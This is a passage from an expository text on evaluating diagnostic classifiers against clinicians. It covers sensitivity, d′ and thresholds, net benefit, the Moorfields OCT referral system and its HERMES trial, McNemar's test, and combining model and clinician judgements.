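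Simulated screening gives a cleaner result because researchers control the conditions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments that added fake targets to a search task in which real ones were rare. In the second experiment, participants found more targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and their "sensitivity" did not increase. In this literature, sensitivity usually means d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, rather than the share of diseased patients found, which did go up. Raising the apparent prevalence therefore moved the participants' threshold without changing their skill.

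Thresholds can also shift during a working day. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway's breast screening programme, in which radiologists read mammograms in batches. Both true positives and false positives became less common further into a batch. A loss of skill through fatigue would explain the fall in true positives but not the fall in false positives. The fall in both suggests that readers became more reluctant to flag a mammogram, perhaps because they had just cleared a long run of normal ones.

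Fear of being sued should encourage over-calling and so work against the effect of rarity. Patients may sue a radiologist for missing a cancer but seldom for an unnecessary extra scan. This explanation is plausible, but direct evidence that fear of lawsuits changes how clinicians read tests is harder to find. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, a clinician describes treating many patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia", which could reflect worry about a lawsuit or about the patient.

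In a reader study, nobody can sue over an archived case and no patient suffers from a miss, which should make readers more conservative than they are at work. But the high share of diseased patients should make them more aggressive. The net effect is hard to predict for a particular study, and readers' skill may change too. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms that they had previously read in the clinic. They had performed better on average in the clinic, and had differed less from one another.

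That seems to contradict the results of Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic. One possible reason is that hospital records can make a hospital's own readings look more accurate than they were, because a cancer that nobody flagged may never be recorded. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, knew the answer for every mammogram they inserted. Neither study supports assuming that readers use the same operating point at work as in the laboratory.

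Matching the classifier's threshold to the readers' doesn't correct for a test set in which disease is more common than in the clinic. If half the test patients are ill, the readers may adopt a lower threshold than usual, and researchers will then match the classifier to a threshold that the readers wouldn't use in the clinic. The classifier will keep that threshold in a clinic where disease is rare unless someone decides to change it.

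### When readers differ in skill as well

Clinicians rarely differ in threshold alone. *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature* gives full counts for three radiologists who judged from MRI scans whether 604 lymph nodes near rectal cancers contained tumour. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* gives figures for three radiologists who looked for tuberculosis on chest CT scans of patients, 55 of whom had it.

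| Task | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph nodes | Junior | 37% | 84% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | Middle grade | 55% | 71% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| | Senior | 39% | 95% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Tuberculosis | 8 years' experience | 73% | 82% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| | 15 years' experience | 69% | 74% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| | 22 years' experience | 84% | 63% | 1.3 | −0.3 |

The junior and middle-grade radiologists who judged lymph nodes were equally skilled, and the middle-grade one found 57 more malignant nodes than the junior only by calling more nodes malignant. The senior radiologist had twice their d′ but also the highest threshold for calling a node malignant, and so found fewer malignant nodes than the middle-grade radiologist. Ranking the three by sensitivity would therefore put the most skilled radiologist second.

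Experience was associated with the highest threshold in the lymph node study and the lowest in the tuberculosis study, so it doesn't consistently make readers more conservative or more aggressive. The radiologist with 22 years' experience missed nine patients with tuberculosis and the one with eight years missed 15, but that is mostly a difference in threshold. Combining readers can also lower the threshold. When a positive call from any of the three radiologists was enough, they missed only five patients, but specificity fell to 53%. The d′ for that rule is 1.4, about the same as for a single radiologist.

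Larger studies suggest that skill varies a good deal. OBG Management (2008) summarises a study in which 123 radiologists interpreted 35,895 mammograms of women with a sign or symptom of breast cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, and false alarm rates from 0% to 16%. Sensitivity varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false alarm rates, which a difference in threshold can't explain. Some of the spread is probably due to chance, because a radiologist who reads a few hundred of these mammograms sees only a few cancers.

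*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) analysed more than four million chest X-rays from patients who might have had pneumonia, which was enough data to deal with the problem of chance. The X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist received a similar mix of patients. The study counted a miss when a radiologist did not report pneumonia but a doctor diagnosed it within days.

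Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases of it. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed it most often would miss the fewest cases, so they must also differ in skill. SIEPR, their Stanford institute, reports that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases and 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia.

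Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's model also explains why weaker readers would be more aggressive. They estimate that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as much worse than a false alarm. A skilled radiologist can avoid most misses without calling many healthy patients ill, but a less skilled one can't tell the doubtful cases apart, so the safest response is to call more of them pneumonia. An aggressive pattern may therefore be a sensible way to cope with low skill, and a guideline requiring every radiologist to diagnose at the same rate could make the weaker ones miss even more cases. They estimate that training radiologists to be more accurate would do more good than a uniform rule.

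The kidney clinicians' low d′ and negative c would fit this account. A classifier can show the same pattern if developers who fear missing disease set a low threshold on a model that separates patients poorly.

### When one confusion matrix is not enough

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. In medicine, the curve for diseased patients is often wider because disease ranges from barely visible to obvious. Suppose it is one and a half times as wide as the healthy curve, and its centre is two of the healthy curve's standard deviations above the healthy average. A reader with a low threshold might then have 84% sensitivity and 69% specificity, for a d′ of 1.5. With a higher threshold, the same reader would have 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity, for a d′ of 2.0. The higher d′ makes the reader look more skilled at the conservative threshold, although their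 ability is the same.

The whole difference in d′ in the eye study could arise because the evidence varies more among the diseased eyes than among the others. If it varies about 1.8 times as much, a single ROC curve passes through both the model's operating point and the ophthalmologists'. The area under that curve is 0.993, close to the model's published 0.990. The model and the 47 doctors voting together may therefore have been equally skilled and differed only in threshold.

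More generally, when one side finds more disease and also raises more false alarms, it is always possible to draw a curve through both points. One matrix from each side then can't show whether they differ in skill. A matrix is more informative when one side is better on both measures, because no change of threshold can make a reader better at both. Li and colleagues found examples in both directions, for two other diseases on the same 300 photographs:

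| | Disease found | Others cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma damage, model | 45 of 46 | 252 of 254 |
| Glaucoma damage, ophthalmologists' vote | 42 of 46 | 249 of 254 |
| Late macular degeneration, model | 39 of 47 | 245 of 253 |
| Late macular degeneration, ophthalmologists' vote | 43 of 47 | 248 of 253 |

The model did better on both measures for glaucoma and worse on both for macular degeneration. A shift in threshold can't explain these differences, but chance could, because each amounts to only three or four photographs.

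The measures also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%. If the model had found all 45 cases of retinopathy, z(100%) would be infinite and so would d′. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each cell of the matrix, but the result then depends heavily on the correction.

A reader can also seem aggressive or conservative because of where the reference standard sets its cutoff. If a panel calls only advanced disease positive, a reader who uses a slightly earlier cutoff will seem aggressive even if both see the same findings. In the eye study, ten of the model's false alarms were photographs of mild retinopathy, just below the cutoff for referral.

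Researchers need more than one operating point from each reader to separate skill from threshold properly. Confidence ratings can supply these points, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Researchers can also ask the same readers to judge two comparable sets of cases, flagging anything doubtful in one set and only what they would biopsy in the other. If both of a reader's points lie below the classifier's curve, the classifier is probably better at distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who don't, whatever threshold that reader prefers at work.

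## Weighing errors by the harm they do

The measures d′ and c describe how well a reader separates ill patients from healthy ones and how readily the reader calls disease. They don't show whether the reader's threshold is good for patients, which depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. In the invented clinic of 1,000 patients, Readers A and B were equally accurate, with 90 errors each. This table adds up the harm of the errors, using one false alarm as the unit:

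| | Misses | False alarms | Harm if a miss equals one false alarm | Harm if a miss equals nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 60 | 30 | 90 | 570 |
| Reader B | 30 | 60 | 90 | 330 |
| Classifier | 20 | 90 | 110 | 270 |

The classifier does the most harm if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and the least if a miss is nine times worse. Accuracy counts the two errors as equally harmful, so it is not a neutral measure.

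### The threshold that minimises harm

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being ill. If the doctor calls the patient healthy, the chance of a miss is p, so the expected harm is p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the harm of one miss. If the doctor calls the patient diseased, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Calling disease is the better choice when its expected harm is lower, which happens when p is above

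p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold p* is 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The 10% threshold that surgeons use with ADNEX therefore implies that undertreating an ovarian cancer is as bad as nine unnecessarily extensive operations.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula by comparing the harm of treating a healthy person with the benefit of treating an ill one. This version shows that the harm of a miss depends on how much treatment would have helped. If an effective new drug replaces a poor one, misses become more harmful and the threshold should fall, even though the test hasn't changed.

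Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because it is already part of p. A patient with a given scan is less likely to be ill in a clinic where the disease is rare, so fewer patients there will reach the threshold.

The formula works only if the model's scores are true probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients it scores at 10% turn out to be ill. The invented classifier is not calibrated. Lowering its threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 15 ill patients and 180 healthy ones, so only 8% of the patients who score between 0.1 and 0.3 are ill. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 0.1, but the errors at that threshold add up to 315 units of harm (5 misses and 270 false alarms), compared with 270 units at 0.3. Developers can correct such scores using data from the clinic's own patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend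 that every study include a calibration plot, which compares the predicted risks with the share of patients who were ill.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same reasoning to compare whole sets of decisions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* defines it as

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p* / (1 − p*)

where n is the number of patients. The last part of the formula is the exchange rate between the two kinds of error. At a p* of 10% it is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one correctly detected case.

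Reader B found 70 ill patients and raised 60 false alarms. At a p* of 10%, the net benefit is 70/1,000 − 60/1,000 × 1/9, which is about 0.063. That is as good as finding 63 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. The table gives the results per 1,000 patients for three values of p*:

| | p* = 10% (a miss equals 9 false alarms) | p* = 25% (3 false alarms) | p* = 50% (1 false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
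| Reader A | 37 | 30 | 10 |
| Reader B | 63 | 50 | 10 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 70 | 50 | −10 |
| Call everyone diseased | 0 | −200 | −800 |
| Call everyone healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is better than Reader B if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, equal at exactly three times, and worse below that. At a threshold p* of 50%, the classifier's net benefit is negative, so patients would be better off without it.

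Researchers have to get the exchange rate from doctors or patients. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking doctors for the largest number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of ten means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer, or a p* of 10%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

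Since people will choose different values of p*, researchers often plot net benefit across a range of them. This plot is called a decision curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, advise recommending a test if it has the highest net benefit across the range of preferences that doctors and patients could reasonably hold.

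Decision curves can unfairly favour a model over a clinician, because the model's threshold usually changes with p* while the clinician's recorded answers stay the same. A radiologist told that the hospital now considered misses much worse would call more scans suspicious, but the study has only the original answers. The table above avoids this problem by keeping the classifier's threshold fixed too.

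### A break-even calculation

Researchers don't always need to know exactly how much more harm one type of error does than another. They can calculate the ratio of harms at which the model and the clinicians would be equally good, then consider whether the true ratio is likely to be higher or lower.

In the diabetic eye disease study by Li and colleagues, the model found three more of the 45 cases than the ophthalmologists' majority vote did, but it also raised 18 more false alarms, or six for each extra case. The model is preferable if a miss is worse than six false alarms, which corresponds to a p* below 14%.

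This figure applies only to a group in which 15% of patients have the disease, as in the test. Suppose the model screened 10,000 people and 1% of them, or 100, had referable retinopathy. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would find about 7 more cases than the ophthalmologists and raise about 700 more false alarms among the 9,900 others. The break-even figure is then about 105 false alarms per miss, and the corresponding p* is just under 1%. In general,

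break-even ratio = (difference in false alarm rate / difference in sensitivity) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

A false alarm in eye screening usually means an appointment with a specialist, while a miss can mean that the disease gets worse until the next screening. Many people would probably accept six extra appointments to avoid one miss, but fewer would accept 105. At 1% prevalence, a screening programme would do better to raise the model's threshold above the one used in the test.

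The break-even figure is also uncertain because it depends on a difference of three cases. If the model had found one more case, the figure would be 4.5 in the test group and about 79 at 1% prevalence. If it had found one fewer, the figures would be 9 and about 157.

### Retinal scans at Moorfields Eye Hospital

So far each decision has had two possible answers, but doctors often have to choose among several. In 2018, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published an influential study of such a decision, *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. They built a system that recommends how soon a patient should see a retinal specialist, based on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional scan of the retina.

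The system uses two neural networks. The first labels every point in the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pocket of fluid or a blink. It learned from 877 scans in which specialists had marked these classes by hand on about three of the 128 slices. The second network turns the resulting map into a referral recommendation, after training on 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. The researchers trained five copies of each network and averaged the results from all 25 pairings.

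The hospital used four levels of referral:

| Level | Typical reason | Patients in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Abnormal new blood vessels growing under the retina, as in "wet" macular degeneration | 252 |
| Semi-urgent | Swelling of the retina, for example from diabetes | 230 |
| Routine | Other retinal disease that can wait | 266 |
| Observation only | None of the above | 249 |

De Fauw and colleagues based the reference standard for the 997 test patients on the patients' later medical records. Junior and senior graders who did not take part as readers reviewed the full notes to establish the final diagnosis and the best referral decision in hindsight. This is a stronger standard than a panel's opinion of the same scans because it includes information that neither the model nor the readers had. The researchers left out scans too poor to interpret, scans they could not label and conditions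 with fewer than ten cases, so the test cases were probably somewhat easier than those in a normal clinic.

The readers, who all worked at Moorfields, were four consultant ophthalmologists specialising in the retina, with 11.5 to 21 years' experience, and four specially trained optometrists, with 2.5 to 15 years' experience. They judged every patient twice, at least a week apart. The first time, they had only the OCT scan, like the model. The second time, they also had a photograph of the retina, the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, and, where available, a vision test result and a short clinical summary.

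On the scan alone, the model chose the wrong level for 55 of the 997 patients (5.5%). The two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, which is 12 or 13 more patients, a difference that chance could explain. The model was significantly better than the other six readers.

The readers improved with the extra information. The model was still significantly better than one specialist and two optometrists, but its differences from the other five readers (three specialists and two optometrists) could be due to chance. A study that had given the readers only the scan would have reported that the model outperformed most of them, even though it was only about as good as most of them when they had their usual information.

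Because the readers always judged the scan alone first, some of their improvement may have come from practice or remembering cases. Practice would have made the second comparison harder for the model, so it can't explain why the model still matched the best readers. The cases were hard even with all the information, and the eight readers agreed on only 63.5% of them.

### Reading a four-by-four matrix

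An error rate of 5.5% doesn't show how serious the errors were. Sending an urgent patient home and giving a healthy person a routine appointment both count as one error. With four levels, the confusion matrix has 16 cells, four for correct decisions and 12 for different kinds of error:

| True level | Called urgent | Called semi-urgent | Called routine | Called observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
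| Urgent | correct | too low | too low | too low (worst error) |
| Semi-urgent | too high | correct | too low | too low |
| Routine | too high | too high | correct | too low |
| Observation only | too high | too high | too high | correct |

Correct decisions lie on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. Errors below it are over-diagnosis, in which a patient gets a more urgent referral than necessary. Errors above it are under-diagnosis, in which a patient waits too long or gets no appointment. The further a cell is from the diagonal, the bigger the mistake.

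Each row covers the patients who truly belonged at one level. Dividing the top left cell by the 252 urgent patients gives the sensitivity for urgent disease. Each column covers one recommendation, and dividing its correct cell by the column total gives the share of those recommendations that were right. Drawing a line between two levels reduces the matrix to a two-by-two one. For example, a line after "urgent" separates urgent patients from everyone else, and De Fauw and colleagues report an AUC of 0.992 for the model on that distinction.

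When a diagnosis has more than two levels, over-diagnosis and under-diagnosis correspond to false alarms and misses. A reader is aggressive if most errors lie below the diagonal and conservative if most lie above it.

The model made no errors in the top right cell, which counts urgent patients sent to observation only. This is reassuring, but there were only 252 urgent patients. A system that made this mistake in one of every 85 urgent cases, on average, would have about a 5% chance of making none in a test of that size.

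### Penalty points

De Fauw and colleagues also assigned penalty points to each of the 12 kinds of error. For urgent patients, the points were roughly the number of weeks of treatment delay the error would cause, with a maximum of 100 for a patient sent to observation only, whom the hospital would not call back. The researchers set the other penalties relative to these, and penalized over-diagnosis less than under-diagnosis. The values came from the judgement of the project's own clinical experts.

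The model had a lower average penalty per patient than any of the eight readers. But the researchers had used a separate set of 993 scans to adjust the model's outputs to the penalty table. They adjusted one version to balance accuracy with low penalties, and another only to keep penalties low. They simply told the readers to choose a referral level and record what they saw. A reader who knew that a missed urgent case carried a 100-point penalty might have referred more doubtful patients urgently.

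A more basic objection is that the choice of weights can decide which reader scores better. Suppose Reader C sends four urgent patients to observation only and gives 56 healthy people a routine appointment, while Reader D gives 60 semi-urgent patients a routine appointment. Each makes 60 errors. If sending an urgent patient to observation only counts for 100 penalty points and an unnecessary routine appointment counts for one, Reader C has 456 points. Reader D has 300 if a delayed semi-urgent patient counts for five points, but 600 if that patient counts for ten. The confusion matrix gives no basis for choosing between five and ten.

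*Decision curve analysis revisited* acknowledges that the weighting is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. A person who already has poor sight in one eye may fear a missed diagnosis in the other far more than an extra hospital visit. But using an error rate is also a choice of weights, because it counts every mistake equally, which almost nobody thinks is right for urgent eye disease.

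Researchers can make the result depend less on their own judgment by having outside clinicians or patients set the weights before the test, and by recalculating the scores with a range of weights. If one side makes fewer errors of every kind, it scores better whatever the weights are. If the better scorer changes within the range of weights that reasonable people would accept, the study has not shown which side is better for patients.

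### What became of the system

At the time, DeepMind said that the research would have to become a product and go through clinical trials and regulatory approval before anyone used it in practice. If it succeeded, Moorfields could use it free for five years. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) reports that the agreements moved to Google Health in September 2019. By then, Pearse Keane, the Moorfields ophthalmologist who led the collaboration, had compared the system to a record-breaking concept car that still had to become a vehicle people could use, according to AOP's *Beautiful mind* (2019).

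In the 2018 study, the original system chose the wrong referral level for 46.6% of patients scanned on a different manufacturer's machine. After the researchers retrained the first network with 152 hand-marked scans from the new machine, the error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients.

A British trial called HERMES then tested the system on patients whom high street optometrists suspected of having retinal disease. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* that the system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. It supported scanners from two manufacturers, and some images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format.

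For the question of whether a patient needed any referral, the model had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 20%. These percentages and their confidence intervals imply that it referred 163 of the 169 patients who needed a referral, but also 28 of the 35 who didn't. For urgent referrals, its results can be set beside those of the trial's clinicians, although each row covers a different group of patients:

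| Urgent referrals in HERMES | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital specialists reviewing cases remotely | 96% | 99% |
| Community optometrists | 74% | 80% |
| Model, scan alone | 74% | 90% |

The model missed about 7 of 27 urgent patients. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it was less accurate than hospital specialists and about as good as community optometrists at urgent referrals. In 2018 it had matched the best specialists, although on different patients and with scans from the hospital's own machines.

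Part of the change comes from a disagreement about which findings need a hospital visit. The trial's full report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), also scores the model against its built-in referral rules. By those rules, every patient it referred needed a referral, including the 28 whom the clinicians would have left in the community. The clinicians considered the patient's history and preferences as well as the scan, while the model applied the same rules to everyone. Fixed rules contain a judgement about harm, as penalty points do, and in this case the clinicians gave more weight to the harm of an unnecessary visit than the rules did.

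This doesn't explain all of the errors. The published percentages imply that the model called 37 patients urgent. The clinicians judged 17 of them not urgent, and eight were not urgent even by the model's own rules.

*The human driving AI in ophthalmology* (Jones, 2025) quotes Keane as saying in February 2025 that the algorithm was "still not in routine use". Keane explained that experimental code has to be rewritten before it can become a medical device, that regulators want evidence for every type of scanner a product claims to support, and that hospitals are poorly placed to sell software or take on legal liability for it. Keane also said that the health service would not pay without strong evidence of better health or lower costs. HERMES provided some such evidence for remote review by hospital specialists, but not for the model. When optometrists referred patients in the usual way, 24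 of 38 urgent referrals were unnecessary, compared with 1 of 27 when specialists reviewed the scans first.

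## Whether both fail on the same patients

Penalty points and net benefit add up errors without recording which patients they happened to. A classifier and a reader can have identical confusion matrices and still fail different people. Suppose that in the invented clinic both find 80 of the 100 diseased patients, and both raise 90 false alarms among the 900 healthy ones. The overlap between their errors starts to matter when the clinic uses both and treats a patient as diseased if either one says so:

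| Their errors fall on | Diseased found by at least one | False alarms from at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients | 80 | 90 |
| Patients at random, independently | 96 | 171 |
| Entirely different patients | 100 | 180 |

If the classifier and the clinician make errors on the same patients, the second opinion adds nothing. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only four diseased patients but raises nearly twice as many false alarms.

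### The paired table and McNemar's test

To measure the overlap, researchers sort the patients into four groups: those both sides judged correctly, those only the classifier got wrong, those only the reader got wrong, and those both got wrong. McNemar's test uses only the two middle groups, because a patient whom both sides judged correctly, or both misjudged, gives no hint about which side is better. If the two are equally accurate, each remaining patient is like a coin toss that decides which side made the error. With b errors by one side only and c by the other side only, the test statistic is

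(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

In the head impulse study, the two-canal model made six errors, the experts made seven, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.56. If the researchers applied the test to all errors together, that p-value fits only one split, with five errors shared, one by the model alone and two by the experts alone. In that case, the model and the experts were wrong about almost the same people, which their confusion matrices don't show. By chance, they would have shared only about one error.

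Like accuracy, a test on all errors together does not distinguish missed disease from false alarms. Readers A and B made 90 errors each, so b and c are equal however their errors overlap, and the statistic is zero even though A missed twice as many diseased patients as B. Running the test separately on diseased and healthy patients avoids this problem.

### Lesions at the edge of the lung

Yi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published a full paired table in *Grayscale ultrasound radiomics for characterizing subpleural pulmonary lesions*. They trained a model to tell cancer from benign disease, such as tuberculosis or pneumonia, in lesions close enough to the lung's surface for ultrasound to reach. The model combined measurements from one still image with the patient's age and the lesion's position in the lung. Six radiologists with 5 to 15 years' experience judged the same 331 test patients from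 video clips of their scans, without clinical information, and the researchers used their majority vote.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' vote right | 223 | 41 |
| Radiologists' vote wrong | 27 | 40 |

The statistic is (41 − 27)² / 68, or 2.9, which gives p = 0.09, and an exact version of the test gives about 0.11. Yi and colleagues conclude that the model performs on a par with experts, but it misclassified 14 more patients than the vote did. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about half a percentage point in the model's favour to nine points against it, so the model would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points.

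The study calls the radiologists' vote "the reference standard" for this comparison, but the table counts that vote as wrong for 67 patients. The table must instead rely on the final diagnoses, which came from tissue samples, microbiology and follow-up scans.

The counts also conflict with the rest of the study. The model's published accuracies on the two test groups imply 68 errors, but the table lists 81. If someone swapped the 27 and the 40 when compiling the table, the model's total would be exactly 68. McNemar's test would then compare 41 errors with 40 (p = 0.91), and there would be 27 shared errors. With either set of counts, the difference is not significant, and the two sides share at least about twice as many errors as expected by chance. The expected number of shared errors is 16 for the table as printed (67 × 81 / 331) and 14 with the two counts swapped.

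### What shared and separate errors suggest

The classifier and the clinician can fail on the same patients for several reasons. Some cases are hard for both. The ultrasound model did worse on lesions under 3 centimetres, with an AUC of 0.79, and Yi and colleagues attribute this to blurred edges and too little visible texture, which would also make these lesions hard for a radiologist. In other cases the ultrasound image lacks the necessary information, because two diseases can look alike on ultrasound and differ only on a CT scan or in a laboratory culture. Sometimes the reference standard is wrong, so correct answers from both are counted as errors.

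Researchers can often tell whether missing information or a faulty label caused a shared error. If clinicians correct their errors once they see the full file, information was missing. If new specialists who don't know the earlier answers reject the recorded diagnosis, the label was probably faulty.

A model and a clinician can err on the same patients more often than chance predicts without reasoning alike. Differences in difficulty between cases are enough to cause this. A shared tendency toward one diagnosis can also cause it. If both readily diagnose cancer, their errors will be concentrated among benign lesions and overlap there, even if they judge each lesion independently. Counting the overlap separately for diseased and healthy patients removes this second effect.

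A model and a clinician often err on different patients because they have different information. Yi and colleagues argue that their design favoured the radiologists, who could see the lesion move as the patient breathed. But the radiologists didn't know the patient's age, and in the model a 70-year-old has about four times the odds of cancer of a 50-year-old with the same scan measurements and lesion position. Age may explain some of the 27 patients whom the radiologists got wrong and the model got right. In a clinic the radiologists would know the age, so that part of the model's contribution would shrink.

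### Combining a model with clinicians in hospital

A hospital may gain from using both a classifier and its clinicians if they err on different patients. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, measured the possible gain at a hospital in Toronto. On weekdays, a research assistant asked nurses and doctors on the general medical wards which of their patients were likely to die in hospital or need intensive care. A neural network predicted the same outcomes from vital signs and laboratory tests. Because staff had said they would accept at most two false alarms for each true one, the researchers set the network's threshold so that about 30% of the patients it flagged in the training data deteriorated.

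For each of 960 hospital stays, the researchers compared one clinician's prediction with the model's highest score in the preceding 48 hours. The event counts here follow from their percentages:

| Who predicted high risk | Patients | Died or needed intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 7 (60%) |
| Model only | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| Clinician only | 54 | 14 (27%) |
| Neither | 872 | 32 (4%) |

Of the 61 events, 22 (36%) happened to patients about whom the model and the clinician disagreed. On their own, the clinicians caught about 33% of events and the model about 25%. Flagging a patient when either one did caught 49%, and a third of the patients flagged this way deteriorated. In about half the events, neither had flagged the patient. The clinicians were better at predicting deaths, and the model was better at predicting intensive care.

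The combination had an AUC of 0.71, lower than the model's 0.77. This doesn't show that combining them did harm, because the lower figure comes from a single operating point, as does the ophthalmologists' AUC in the eye disease study.

A more serious problem is that the combined rule flags 88 patients and the model only 34, so the combined rule would catch more events even if the clinicians added little skill. A fair test would lower the model's threshold until it also flagged 88. A separate analysis in the study, which used the model's predictions from the whole stay, gives a hint of the result. The model alone caught 60% of events, and 34% of the patients it flagged deteriorated. That is better than the combination did in the 48-hour comparison, though clinicians might also have caught more if someone had asked them around the clock.

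### When a second opinion is worth adding

Suppose clinicians act on the model's warnings as well as their own judgement. The model then changes care only for patients it flags and the clinicians had cleared. Acting on its warnings does more good than harm if the share of those patients who are ill is higher than p*, the threshold probability from the previous section. A model that is less accurate overall than the clinicians can meet this condition, and a more accurate one can fail it if the only ill patients it flags are ones the clinicians had already found.

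The Toronto staff's limit of two false alarms for each true one corresponds to a p* of one third. Among patients whom only the model flagged, 35% deteriorated, so adding the model's flags to the clinicians' narrowly meets that limit. Among patients whom only a clinician flagged, 27% deteriorated, so adding the clinicians' flags to the model's does not meet it. The combined figure of 33% doesn't show this difference because it includes the 11 patients whom both flagged. With so few events, either result could easily change in another sample.

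Wu and Wang (2026), in *Information rather than architecture*, looked at patients whom clinicians had cleared. They studied 879 women in China whose doctors had examined the cervix under magnification and taken a biopsy. The biopsies showed precancerous changes of grade 2 or worse, the usual threshold for treatment, in 242 women. Before the biopsy result, clinicians had recorded a negative judgement for 120 of the 242.

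The researchers then ranked the 682 cleared women by risk, using a simple statistical formula based on age, reproductive history, virus tests, cell samples and examination findings. Of the 136 women in the top 20%, 41 had the disease. A random choice of 136 would have included about 24 women with the disease. Treating all 136 as positive would raise sensitivity from 50% to 67% and lower specificity from 88% to 73%.

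The formula discriminated only weakly among the cleared women, with an AUC of 0.64. Even so, 30% of the women it picked out had the disease, so it adds value for anyone whose p* is below 30%. Wu and Wang's own net benefit analysis of a slightly different rule showed a gain at a p* of 10% or 20% and none at 30%. At 10%, however, referring every woman would have been almost as good.

Their figures also depend on a second look recognising the disease in all 41 women, although the clinicians had already examined and cleared them. In a group of 103 women from two other hospitals, the top 20% of the cleared women included four with the disease, against 3.4 expected by chance. That group was too small to settle whether the gain would carry over, but it provides no sign that it would.

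### How a combination can do worse

When both sides give a score, a hospital can combine the scores. Let d₁ and d₂ be the d′ values of the better and the weaker partner, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores among patients with the same true diagnosis. If the scores follow the equally wide bell curves used earlier, the best possible weighting gives

combined d′ = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²))

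For a better partner with a d′ of 2.0 and a weaker one with 1.5, the results are:

| Correlation between scores | Best weighting | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The weaker partner's score adds nothing when the correlation ρ equals d₂/d₁, which is 0.75 here. At lower correlations it helps, provided the weights are right. At higher ones it could help only if the hospital subtracted it, which would be fragile. At a correlation of 0.75, a plain average is worse than the better partner alone because it gives the weaker score too much weight.

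The same thing can happen with yes-or-no answers. In the lung study as printed, the model and the radiologists' vote disagreed on 68 patients, and the vote was right on 41 of them. Anyone settling those disagreements would have to be right more than 60% of the time to improve on the vote. Settling them by coin toss would leave about 74 errors in total, more than the vote's 67.

A clinician who sees a model's answer is in much the same position. In the second prostate MRI study, readers did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. Physicians can also make good use of a model about as accurate as they are. In *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography*, 34 physicians worked with an algorithm that was 91% accurate. Their median sensitivity rose from 95% to 99% and their median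 specificity from 90% to 95%, although some of that gain may come from taking a second look. The Toronto study combined the predictions only by calculation, and Verma and colleagues point out that regular exposure to a model could sharpen clinicians' judgement or make them dependent on the model.

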